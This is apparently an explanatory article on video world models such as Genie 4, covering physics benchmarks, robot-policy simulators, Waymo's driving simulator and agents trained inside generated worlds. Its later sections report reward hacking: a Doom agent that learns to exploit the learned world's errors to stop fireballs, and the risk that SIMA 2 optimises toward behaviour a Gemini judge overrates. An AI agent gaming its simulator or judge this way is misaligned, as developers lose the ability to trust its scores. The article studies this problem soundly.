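In Unity, a widely used game engine, the time step $\Delta t$ is a fiftieth of a second by default. The calculation does not use the object's colour or texture.

A world model like Genie 4 predicts how a scene will continue based on how scenes that look similar usually continue. This works well most of the time because, for example, most things that look like wood weigh about as much as wood.

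The two methods part company when an object's weight doesn't match its looks. Suppose a wooden ball rolls at 2 metres a second straight into a stationary ball that looks the same. If the collision loses no energy, and leaving out the balls' spin, their speeds afterwards are

$$v_1' = \frac{m_1-m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,v_1, \qquad v_2' = \frac{2m_1}{m_1+m_2}\,v_1$$

| Second ball | First ball after the collision | Second ball after the collision |
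|---|---|---|
| **Same mass** | Stops | 2.0 m/s forwards |
| **Ten times the mass (lead core)** | 1.6 m/s backwards | 0.4 m/s forwards |
| **A tenth of the mass (hollow)** | 1.6 m/s forwards | 3.6 m/s forwards |

Until the balls touch, the frames are the same in all three cases. A network that draws the first row hasn't made a mistake, since a person watching couldn't have made a better prediction. But if the user has typed that the second ball has a lead core, the network has the information it needs and should draw the second row. Its training data probably includes very few videos of wooden balls with lead inside.

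Popular AI suggests repeating a collision under changed conditions, but repeating it with nothing changed would also test whether a generated object has a consistent weight. If the first ball bounces back, the other ball must be heavier, and it should still be heavier when the collision is repeated. An engine would reuse the stored mass, while Genie 4 would have to work it out from earlier frames. Consistent weight matters much more for a robot learning to lift things than for a film scene.

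The prompt can also describe the motion being tested. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the model has learned the scene's dynamics, or just because the prompt mentions falling. Google's satin clip has this weakness, because its prompt describes how the cloth billows, ripples and lifts. A stricter test would mention only the cloth and a west wind, then reverse the wind with a live prompt.

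A big practical advantage of prediction is that a world model uses about the same amount of computation for a frame of surf as for a frame of brick wall. Simulating splashing water from forces takes so much computation that most games fake it. Semafor's *DeepMind’s new AI Genie 3 could change physics modeling* (2025) singled out the water in Genie 3's launch videos, where waves crash against a barrier and throw up spray. Developers can also combine prediction with simulation. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes PhysDreamer, a system that couples a video generator with an explicit physical simulation to make objects respond more plausibly when someone pushes them.

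### Tests with known answers

*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (Kang et al., 2024) tested whether video generators learn physical laws by training some from scratch on simulated videos of balls that moved at a constant speed, collided or flew in an arc. Using simulations let the researchers control everything the networks had seen. The largest training sets contained three million videos.

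For speeds and sizes within the range of the training videos, the predictions were accurate, and they improved with more data and larger networks. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times as large or more, and neither more data nor larger networks helped much. The networks seemed to copy the most similar training example, prioritising colour over size, speed and shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a network shown a blue ball turned it into a blue square. A network that works like this would probably treat the ball with the lead core as an ordinary wooden one.

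The networks did better with new combinations of familiar things. When Kang and colleagues raised the number of scene types in training from 6 to 60, the share of videos that human judges found physically wrong fell from 67% to 10%.

Motamed and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested finished video generators on real events. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 396 clips of 66 scenarios, such as falling objects and spreading liquids, each filmed twice from three angles. A model received the opening three seconds or a single frame and generated the next five seconds. The score compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos. Real events never repeat exactly, so a score of 100 means that a generated video matches the real one as closely as the two takes match each other. The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored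 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored 10, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones.

Some benchmarks use a coarser scale. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it obeys, including gravity and the rule that solid objects don't pass through each other. A video loses a point if a cup floats, but it could keep all five if a ball rebounds at half the correct speed.

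A newer benchmark, *WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compares Project Genie and five other world models directly with a physics engine. The researchers built nine scenes in Unity and carried out matching actions in Unity and in each model. The paper dates from October, before Genie 4 came to Project Genie, so the results almost certainly describe Genie 3. Several of the researchers work for Unity, which has a stake in how world models compare with engines. They have published their code, so others can repeat the tests.

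Hu and colleagues estimated the momentum and energy of the balls in the billiards scene from the video. Project Genie's error was 26.8%. Unity's own video, measured the same way, had an error of 4.9%, so most of Project Genie's error comes from the world model rather than the measurement. One ball's final position was off by 0.83 metres on average, which would be more than a quarter of the length of a full-size carom table, though they count it as close tracking.

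The domino scene has four stages: a ball rolls, hits something, topples it and sets off a cascade. An AI judge answered questions about each video. For single stages in Project Genie's videos, 90% of its answers were correct, compared with 100% for Unity. But the judge found the whole chain intact in 3 of 15 Project Genie runs, compared with 13 of 15 for Unity. With so few runs, Project Genie's true rate could be from 4% to 48%, which is still far below Unity's. In the kitchen fire, too, each event can look right while the sequence goes wrong.

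Some errors that look like bad physics occur because the model doesn't follow the steering commands correctly. In a scene with a ball and ramps, Project Genie tended to move the ball against the commanded direction, though results varied a lot between runs. In a racing scene, its car took the turn but overshot the endpoint by 9.4 metres. A rival model, Matrix-Game 2.0, left the car stationary and moved the camera past it.

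Genie 3 can model "complex physical properties such as water and lighting", according to the abstract of the NeurIPS keynote on Genie 3. Hu and colleagues tested both. Individual shadows in Project Genie were fairly steady, but the sun directions implied by different objects differed by an average of 66 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for two compass directions picked at random.

In the water test, the simulator tilts and shakes a sealed bottle. HY-WorldPlay, another world model, matched Unity's pictures much more closely than Project Genie did, partly because it drew the bottle at half the proper size, which left more room for a well-matched background. Its liquid surface was no closer to Unity's than Project Genie's was. Unity's water follows a simplified formula for sloshing, so the test measures agreement with Unity more than with real water.

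Other teams have published related benchmarks this year. *WBench* (2026) covers physics over several rounds of interaction. *WorldRoamBench* used browser automation to send Genie 3 a fixed series of key presses, and the same technique should work on Genie 4's web version.

### What larger models can do

The best evidence for the other side comes from tasks the models weren't trained to do. For *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated more than 18,000 videos, mostly with Veo 3. In one test, the model received a picture of a five-by-five maze and had to animate a path to the exit. Within ten attempts, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes, while Veo 2 solved 14%. Veo 3 could also often show which objects float, how things burn and how air resistance slows a fall. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) gives the example of a basketball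 that bounces down a staircase, deforms on impact and appears to obey gravity and conserve momentum.

Copying the most similar training clip doesn't explain well how Veo could solve a new maze. But with ten attempts per maze, a success rate of about one in seven per attempt could be enough to solve 78% of them, and a live world allows only one attempt. Veo also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and that model may have contributed to some of the solutions. Wiedemer and colleagues tested Gemini alone on several of the tasks, including the mazes, and found that it couldn't reliably solve them from the picture.

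Larger models also seem to do better on Physics-IQ. In 2025, the Chinese company Sand AI reported that its video generator Magi-1 scored about 42 with 4.5 billion parameters and 56 with 24 billion, compared with VideoPoet's 29.5. All three started from the opening seconds of the video. When the larger Magi-1 started from a single picture, its score dropped to about 30. A still picture of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling. Genie 4 is better placed once a session is running, because it has earlier frames to work from.

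These results are compatible with those of Kang and colleagues. Physics-IQ shows fairly ordinary events, and the additional video used to train a larger model probably includes something close to most of them. More training video leaves fewer cases uncovered, but the ball with the lead core may remain one of them. That may be good enough for a tool that generates everyday scenes, but a designer who wants to test an unfamiliar mechanism still needs a physics engine.

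### A platform full of people

People are much better at spotting an unnatural walk than a wrong rebound. In 1973, the psychologist Gunnar Johansson filmed people in the dark with about a dozen lights on their joints. Viewers recognised a walking person almost at once from the moving lights alone. Google's claim about natural movement is therefore easier to check by eye than its claim about collisions, at least when one person is close to the camera.

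At a normal pace, a person takes about two steps a second, or one every 12 frames. The foot on the ground has to stay in place while the body passes over it, or the person seems to skate. The poses also have to come in the right order. A backward walk uses much the same poses as a forward one in reverse, so if the model drew a passenger walking backwards by mistake, each frame could still look fine on its own.

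A crowd adds the problem of what everyone wants. The physicists Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár proposed a way to compute this in 1995, and their "social force" model treats a pedestrian somewhat like an object in a physics engine:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{v_i^{0}e_i - v_i}{\tau} + \sum_{j \neq i} f_{ij} + \sum_{w} f_{iw}$$

Person $i$ wants to walk at speed $v_i^0$ in direction $e_i$ and adjusts to that velocity over a time $\tau$. The forces $f_{ij}$ push the person away from other people, and the forces $f_{iw}$ push the person away from walls. With 30 people on the platform, there are 435 pairs to keep apart. The formula produces believable streams of pedestrians, but someone has to give each pedestrian a destination.

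Genie 4 has to infer people's destinations from the picture, which is even harder than inferring mass. A woman beside the train with a suitcase may be about to board or waiting for her sister. If the network doesn't keep to one of these possibilities, she may walk to the door, turn round and wander back. Gemini could help by writing captions that give a few people something to do, but writing them for everyone on the platform would be much harder, especially if each caption took a second or two to have an effect.

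The people at the back are also very small. If the tokens Google bills for match the network's internal encoding, each token covers 3,840 pixels. A distant passenger 50 pixels tall and 20 wide fills about a quarter of that area, so there is little room to describe separate arms and legs. Hu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their racing scene, where Project Genie scored 1.00 for matching the prompt on foreground objects but 0.76 on the surroundings. The inspector in the navy uniform, who stands close to the camera, should therefore distort less than the commuters behind him.

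Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that one weakness of Genie 3 was that motion tended to die down in busy scenes. This would be hard to spot on a station platform, where people waiting for a train mostly stand still, but obvious in a football match.

Details can also move from one person to another. Google's motorcycle prompt specifies a man without a helmet and a woman with one. In comments collected by Popular AI, Hacker News users noticed that a rider who starts the clip bareheaded later has a helmet. The network may have kept the helmet in the scene without keeping it matched to the right person.

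Google lists interactions between users, several independent agents and their shared surroundings as an open problem for Genie 4, much as it did for Genie 3. Shared worlds are difficult because each user needs a separate view, and the views have to agree. If two users on the railway platform reached for the same suitcase, both screens would have to show the same person picking it up. In 2025, the start-up Enigma Labs built a small example, Multiverse, which imitates a two-player racing game. It combines both players' views into one input and generates the next pair of views together, so that a car overtaking in one also overtakes in the other.

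## A humanoid robot at a board game: testing robots in generated video

Google has also tried Genie 4 as a simulator for robots. In a demonstration from the October launch, Apollo, a humanoid robot made by the Texas company Apptronik, plays checkers. The robot, the board and the pieces exist only in the generated video. According to 智东西, Gemini 4 Argon splits the user's task into steps and sends them as text to Genie 4, which generates video of the robot carrying them out.

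Robot developers like simulators because physical trials are slow and a clumsy robot can break things or hurt people. The drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a skill learned or tested in simulation is used in the physical world. For example, a robot that has practised on a simulated board with too much friction may push real pieces off their squares. Nobody outside Google can tell how large this gap is for Genie 4. Google DeepMind advertises "an infinite playground for robotics simulations" on its model page, but the page includes no success rate for the robot task and no report of a trial on a physical Apollo.

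### One move on the board

In checkers, a piece captures by jumping diagonally over an opposing piece to the empty square behind it. To capture, the robot has to grip its piece, lift it over the other one, set it down and let go, then pick up the captured piece and put it aside. Each caption should change only a small part of the picture. At the start of a game, 23 pieces have to stay put while one moves. 雷峰网 explains that the caption after the grasp has to move the arm and the piece without disturbing the rest of the board, and that the piece has to stay in the hand until the hand opens.

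The system also has to remember what earlier captions did. 雷峰网 describes two ways to manage this. The network can carry the position implicitly in its picture codes, or a separate record can list each object, its place and the result of each step. For checkers, the record would be tiny. The game uses 32 squares, and each is empty or has an ordinary piece or a king of either colour, so any position fits into

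$$32 \times \log_2 5 \approx 74.3 \text{ bits},$$

or 75 in practice. A program could store that for the whole session at almost no cost, whereas a piece that exists only in recent frames may come back after its capture. Google hasn't said which method it uses. Nor does the demonstration show that Genie 4 could last a whole game. At ten seconds a move, the minute or so of interaction listed on the model page has time for six moves, three for each player.

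A bigger uncertainty is what moves the arm. In Google's description of the experiment, Argon writes text and Genie 4 generates video, so the test may not have involved any motor commands. An instruction like "Lift the piece" doesn't specify joint angles or grip force, and a physical Apollo needs a policy that turns camera images into movements.

Google has such a policy. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) presented Gemini Robotics 2, which controls the entire body of Apptronik's Apollo 2. Asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, the real robot walks to a table and picks up the can. Google says it is exploring Genie 4 together with Gemini Robotics, but the model page doesn't explain what the robot policy contributes to the demonstration. If Google ran the same policy on the same board in Genie 4 and on a physical Apollo, the difference in success would measure the gap.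 Popular AI cautions that the demonstration doesn't establish that a robot trained in these worlds would do equally well outside them.

### Thirty-three steps to spell "ARGON"

Two weeks before the launch, Google published a similar experiment with another video model. Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, describes how Argon steered Gemini Omni to make robot hands arrange five scattered Scrabble tiles into the word "ARGON". He calls this "closed-loop steering of video world models". An open-loop planner would write one prompt for the whole task. In a closed loop, the planner inspects each new stretch of video before it writes the next prompt:

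$$c_{k+1} = G(g,\, v_{\le k}), \qquad v_{k+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid v_{\le k},\, c_{k+1})$$

Here $g$ is the goal, $G$ is Argon, $c$ is a prompt and $v$ is a stretch of video. The task took 33 steps, more than six per tile.

The published prompt suggests what tends to go wrong. Argon has to ask for one simple movement in one direction at a time, keep idle hands out of the camera's way, and state which parts of the table become empty after an object moves. The last instruction probably guards against duplicates, since a network that draws the "R" in its new place may also leave one in the old place. Each action also gets a timestamp. Argon works from a rollout that already exists, so it doesn't have to write the next prompt quickly, whereas Genie 4 keeps generating video while Argon plans.

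Argon is probably not the weak point in these experiments. On ERQA, a benchmark of physical and spatial problems, it scored 87%, which Rao reports as the best of any frontier model. It is also easy to check whether five tiles spell a word, but much harder to tell from the video whether real fingers could have moved them that way.

Rao's examples with physical robots provide better evidence on that point. In one, Argon controls Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Spot has to step on the pedal of a bin and drop in empty soda cans. Argon first builds a copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates contact forces, and practises balancing on three legs in the simulation. Spot then steps on the real pedal, and if the simulated balance was wrong, the robot wobbles or falls.

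In another example, Argon uses a real robot arm to stand a mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside. After each movement, it can check the arm's position and whether the gripper is holding anything. If the arm's software returns "grasp_failed", Argon has to look again and recover. This signal comes from the hardware and doesn't depend on how Argon worded the plan. In the Apollo demonstration, Argon apparently gets feedback only from the generated pictures.

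### When the caption decides the result

The model page's other robot example, the arm with the pipette, shows why this matters. The arm, a six-jointed UR5 from the Danish company Universal Robots, drips liquid into a plastic lab plate and sets off electric sparks. Liquid doesn't normally do this. The sparks are in the video because the prompt specifies them, and the liquid may reach the plate for the same reason.

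The main objection to testing robots with captions is that the planner may only be confirming what its own caption put in the picture, whatever the arm did, as with the kitchen sprinkler. With a real arm, position, force and friction determine whether a grasp holds.

雷峰网 illustrates the problem with two attempts at pipetting, one aimed at the right well and one clearly off target. A common type of lab plate has 96 wells, each about 7 millimetres wide, with their centres 9 millimetres apart. A pipette tip that is 4.5 millimetres off is over the plastic between two wells, so the drop should miss regardless of the caption.

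| Caption | Tip over the centre of the well | Tip 4.5 mm to the side |
|---|---|---|
| **"The arm releases a drop"** | The drop lands in the well | The drop lands on the plastic |
| **"The arm puts a drop in the well"** | The drop lands in the well | The drop should still land on the plastic; if it lands in the well, the caption has overridden the arm |

A planner that sees a drop in the well can't tell how good the aim was unless bad aim usually produces a different picture. Assume that half of all attempts are well aimed and that 95% of those end with a drop in the well. If only 5% of the misaligned attempts look successful, then seeing a success makes good aim very likely. If the caption raises that 5% to 90%, the same picture is nearly worthless as evidence:

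$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.05} = 0.95 \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{0.95}{0.95+0.90} \approx 0.51$$

The second simulator would also have a higher overall success rate, about 93% instead of 50%, so a high success rate in generated video can be a bad sign. A robot learning by trial and error in that simulator would have little incentive to aim, because good aim would raise its chance of a reward by only 5 percentage points instead of 90.

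As a remedy, 雷峰网 suggests keeping the starting scene fixed, changing only the action, and checking whether the outcome changes as it should. The check has to use the rules of the task, because two videos that differ only in where a drop lands look almost identical. For checkers, a separate program could verify where the pieces are, whether each move is legal, and who won. It would catch a piece that moved backwards without being a king, but not a grip that would have slipped in reality. It could also repeat errors in the generated frames if it reads the positions from them.

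Changing only the action is awkward in Genie 4, because users steer with keys, a mouse and text. To make the arm miss by half the distance between wells, they would have to write that into the caption, which should stay the same. Users could instead start from two reference images that differ only in the position of the pipette, and use the same caption for both.

Even then, the system might lose the difference. If the plate, about 128 millimetres long, fills half the width of a 720p picture, 4.5 millimetres is about 23 pixels. If Google's billing tokens match the network's picture codes, each code covers the equivalent of a square 62 pixels wide, or about 12 millimetres on the plate, which is more than the distance between two adjacent wells. A code can still record where something is within its area, but training would have to reward keeping that detail.

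### Eight robot policies in a Veo simulator

The best measurements come from a simulator that takes the robot's planned movements as input. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin, Du and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind team tested whether policies that do well in such a simulator also do well on a real robot. The simulator is a version of the video generator Veo 2, further trained on robot recordings. Given a picture of the scene and a series of future robot poses, it generates the video that should result.

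The robot was ALOHA 2, a tabletop system with two arms and four cameras. Its policies receive the camera pictures and an instruction, and produce movements in one-second batches at 50 commands a second. In the simulator, policy and video model take turns:

$$r_k = \pi(x_k,\, g), \qquad x_{k+1} \sim V(\,\cdot \mid x_k,\, r_k)$$

The policy $\pi$ turns the current pictures $x_k$ and the instruction $g$ into poses $r_k$, and the video model $V$ generates what the four cameras would show next. It draws all four views in a single tiled picture, which helps keep them consistent. If the policy moves the gripper to the wrong side of a bowl, the video model receives poses that place the gripper there.

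Choromanski and colleagues compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They varied the objects, backgrounds and instructions to make 80 combinations. Some instructions were in Spanish, and others had typing errors ("put the brwn bar into the top pckt"). Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. Across these tests and later ones with unfamiliar objects, the team ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

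The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. To score the ranking, the team used the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\, \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}]$$

$R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and the last factor is 1 for a wrong order and 0 otherwise. For example, three policies might have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 55%, while the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. The simulator swaps the last two, whose real success rates differ by 5 points, so the MMRV is $(0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 \approx 0.03$. The predictions are 20 to 30 points too low, but that doesn't affect the score. A developer could use this simulator to choose the best policy, but not to decide whether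 it is reliable enough for a factory.

In the actual study, too, the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. This weakens the main objection, because a video model that showed success whenever the task called for it would predict rates that are too high. But the result doesn't show that Genie 4 avoids this problem, since its robot demonstration relies on captions.

The team then tested less familiar situations. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, and recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the policy that had done best in the ordinary tests, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and a new object most. The MMRV was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. If that correlation rests on only the four kinds of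 change, it is weaker evidence than it seems, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate at least that strongly, in either direction, about one time in seven. The comparisons between five policies add support, except with new objects, where all the policies did so badly that there was little difference between them to rank.

The videos also showed how a policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana instead. Developers can see from this that they need to improve how the policy follows instructions. The mistake is also a small sign that the video model doesn't simply generate the outcome described in the instruction.

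For safety tests, Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with hazards that are risky to set up physically. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected scenes in which the danger became clear only from the picture and the instruction together. In one, the policy was told to grab a red block quickly, and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the policy closed a laptop without moving a pair of scissors. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. The simulator can therefore reveal real dangers, but the published examples don't show how many it misses or how often it raises false alarms.

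The Veo simulator was weak at simulating small objects. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else. Checkers pieces are small too, so the Apollo demonstration resembles the tasks the simulator handled poorly. Eight seconds is also too short for many household jobs, and the team considers consistent video of a minute or more from several cameras an important next step. Genie 4 can run for that long, but its developer interface doesn't accept robot poses as input.

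Other groups are working on similar simulators. Before the Veo study, Guo and colleagues and Quevedo and colleagues had used video models to evaluate robot policies on tasks like those in the models' training data. For Genie Envisioner, which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2026, Liao and colleagues trained a video model on a million recorded episodes of robots handling objects. They also use the model's internal features to help a second network choose the robot's actions, so a bad prediction can lead to a failed grasp.

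### Elephants and tornadoes: the Waymo World Model

Parker-Holder told heise online that robotics teams still face a "control problem": getting a robot to reliably grasp any object or walk on any surface. He sees the greatest potential for world models in the next step, understanding how people behave in unpredictable situations. Self-driving cars are already closer to that step. A car has only a few controls and normally touches only the road, so a simulator's trouble with contact matters less, while the behaviour of pedestrians and other drivers matters a great deal.

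Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, introduced a simulator based on Genie 3 in February. The Waymo World Model generates the camera and lidar data a car would record. Lidar finds distances by timing reflected laser pulses, so the generated data has to get an obstacle's distance right as well as its shape. Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, which has no lidar measurements, so Waymo trained it further to generate them.

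Waymo wants the simulator mainly to simulate rare events. Its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by then, so an event that happens once in 100 million miles would have occurred about twice. The published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with text prompts, rearrange the road, traffic lights and other vehicles, or specify how the car drives. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

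Because engineers can control the driving, they can replay a real event with a different decision. In one example, the simulation starts with a recorded encounter with a vehicle driving the wrong way, then switches to generated camera and lidar data. Engineers can also test whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead. Simulators that reconstruct the scene from recordings, such as by Gaussian splatting, break down when the new route strays too far from the original, because the recordings don't show what the car would have seen. Waymo says its model keeps the picture realistic and consistent in such cases.

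To do so, the model has to fill in what the sensors never recorded. If a parked van hid part of the pavement, the model has to generate that area with or without a child standing there. It also has to predict how other drivers would have responded. If the generated drivers brake too readily, going ahead will look safer than it is, much as a well-worded caption can make a bad grasp look good. Engineers can specify the other drivers' behaviour, but the result then depends on their assumptions.

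Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses the simulations to train its driving technology on unusual situations and expects them to help it expand to more markets. But The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. A large number of simulated miles wouldn't show that the training works either, since the simulated traffic could be unrealistic. A better test would train two otherwise identical versions of the driving software, one with the generated scenes and one without, and compare them on recorded emergencies that neither had encountered.

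Waymo could also test the simulator by hiding the end of a recorded drive, generating it from the beginning of the drive and the car's actual steering, and comparing the generated distances with the real lidar data. This would work well for a busy junction, where Waymo has plenty of recordings, but would be much harder for the tornado, the kind of event Waymo most needs to simulate.

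## Agents that learn inside generated worlds

Waymo already uses generated scenes to train its driving software, and Google has long wanted to use Genie to train general-purpose agents in the same way. Google DeepMind (2024) promised "unlimited diverse training environments for future general agents" when it presented Genie 2. A year later, Philip Ball and Stephen Spencer wrote of an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated worlds in the abstract of a workshop talk on Genie 3. On its Genie 4 page, Google DeepMind similarly suggests that agents such as SIMA, Google's game-playing agent, could learn new skills in generated worlds.

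Suppose an agent has to find a lollipop in a sweet shop. It takes in the current frame and presses a key, and the world model draws what the agent would see next. The two take turns until time runs out. A judge then scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\phi(\,\cdot \mid x_{\le t},\, g), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_{\le t},\, a_{\le t}), \qquad \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x_{1:T},\, g)\big]$$

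The policy $\pi_\phi$ chooses the action $a_t$ from the frames $x$ and the goal $g$. The world model $p_\theta$ returns the next frame, and $R$ is the judge's score. Training changes only $\phi$, the numbers in the agent's network.

The robot tests in the Veo simulator used the first two parts of this loop to measure a policy's performance. Training adds the third part, which makes the world model's mistakes more dangerous because an agent can raise its score by finding them.

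### Surviving in a copy of *Doom*

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* is the usual starting point for training agents in generated visual worlds. In their *Doom* scenario, monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs at the agent. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 attempts exceeds 750.

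Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 attempts by an agent that acted at random, and used them to train the compression and prediction networks. The compression network reduced each frame to 64 numbers. The prediction network also learned to predict whether the agent was about to die, so the world model could determine when an attempt ended. The two networks together have about 6.1 million parameters, while the controller that chooses the actions has only 1,088. The researchers trained the controller with an evolutionary algorithm, which tests many versions in the learned world and produces new ones similar to those that survived longest.

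The prediction network predicts a range of possible futures, and a setting called the temperature ($\tau$) controls how widely the system samples from that range. At a low temperature, the most likely future occurs nearly every time. At a high temperature, fireballs take less predictable paths, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in the real game.

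| Temperature | Score in the learned world | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| **0.10** | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| **0.50** | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| **1.00** | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| **1.15** | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| **1.30** | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| **Random actions** | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent survived for almost the full minute in the learned world but only about five and a half seconds in the real game, slightly less than an agent acting at random. A developer choosing only by scores from the learned world would have picked the worst of the five agents.

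At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters never threw a fireball, whatever the agent did. The network had learned that monsters sometimes shoot, but sampling at such a low temperature kept it from ever switching from "no fireball" to "fireball". With no fireballs to avoid, the agent didn't need to cheat, but it also didn't learn to dodge.

### Exploiting the model's mistakes

In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that their agent had found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting during some attempts. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent could move in a way that extinguished it. Neither trick works in *Doom* itself, which the learned world only approximated, least reliably in situations that the recordings hardly covered. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game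 engine's memory.

An agent can end up exploiting errors even without such access, simply because training selects for high scores. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average score in the real game and $\hat J(\pi)$ its score in the learned world:

$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + \varepsilon(\pi)$$

Suppose every policy in a set would survive 500 steps in the real game, but a learned world misjudges each by a random error with a standard deviation of 100. On average, the best of ten policies will seem to survive about 654 steps, and the best of a thousand about 824. Both would still survive 500 steps in the real game, so the longer search has only found a larger error. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the *Doom* case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game" and describes such an agent as one that "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

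A higher temperature helps because it makes the learned world's responses vary, so tricks that rely on an exact response fail. At 1.15, the agent scored 1,092 in the real game, above the 820 of the best entry on the public leaderboard. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the paper, gives the same result. At 1.30, the learned world was too hard, and the agent did worse, though more consistently. The researchers needed the real game to find the best temperature, and robot developers would have to run the equivalent tests on physical robots.

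Agents could also learn tricks that work only in Genie's worlds. Suppose an agent has to find a red mushroom in a generated forest, and the model draws new undergrowth each time the agent looks back at the same spot. If each new patch has a 5% chance of including a red mushroom, an agent that keeps turning on the spot will find one within 20 redraws about 64% of the time. In a real forest, it would see the same ground on every turn. Practising in thousands of different forests wouldn't remove the problem, because the same model generates all of them and the trick could work in every one.

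### SIMA 2 in Genie 3's worlds

Google has tried the full loop with SIMA 2, an agent that plays 3D games with a virtual keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes it as a Gemini Flash-Lite model further trained on mostly human gameplay in games such as *Valheim* and *No Man's Sky*. It receives the same picture as a human player and no hidden information from the game. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called playing in real time from the picture alone "hard mode", according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

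Gemini can't do this well without special training. On tasks from the training environments, the ordinary Flash-Lite model succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%. SIMA 2 came close to human players and roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1. But the training also lowered its scores on math and science tests by 15% and 20%, respectively, relative to the original model, declines the team calls modest.

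The team also used two Gemini models to let SIMA 2 practice without human help. One sets tasks that the agent can probably complete from where it is. The other scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and how directly it went about it. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts.

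The team divided the Genie 3 worlds into urban ones for training and natural ones for testing. Most tasks involved navigating to an object, such as the lollipop in the sweet shop or, in the test worlds, a red mushroom. After training, SIMA 2's scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. The trained agent also beat the original on most of the natural tasks, although it had not practised in those worlds.

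The second result is more interesting because an agent that had only memorised shops and streets wouldn't get better at finding mushrooms. But the points are on Gemini's scoring scale and are not percentages of tasks completed. Gemini also supplied the scores used in training, so some of the gain may come from behaviour that Gemini scores higher than a person would. Genie 3 generated both the streets and the forests, so part of what SIMA 2 learned could be how Genie 3 responds to key presses, which would help in any Genie 3 world but nowhere else. The team calls the experiment preliminary and didn't report testing the Genie-trained agent in an ordinary game or on a robot.

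The more impressive results come from *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that wasn't part of SIMA 2's original training. The agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. After several rounds of practice, it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. In a second experiment, the task setter focused on the agent's weaknesses, including the crafting menu. When people gave it instructions, the resulting agent got much further through the game's sequence of tools and buildings than the original SIMA 2 had, and it built a shelter within an hour.

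*ASKA* has menus, an inventory and buildings that stay where the player puts them. The Genie 3 tasks involved little more than walking to a target, so they don't show that an agent could learn crafting or any other long job in a generated world. Togelius was open-minded about using SIMA 2 for robotics, but said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games".

### Diamonds from recorded play

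Dreamer 4, another Google DeepMind agent, learned a much longer task inside a world model, but the model covered only one game, Minecraft. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) wanted an agent to obtain diamonds in the game without ever practising in it. A player has to chop wood, make a series of tools, find and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe and dig for the diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

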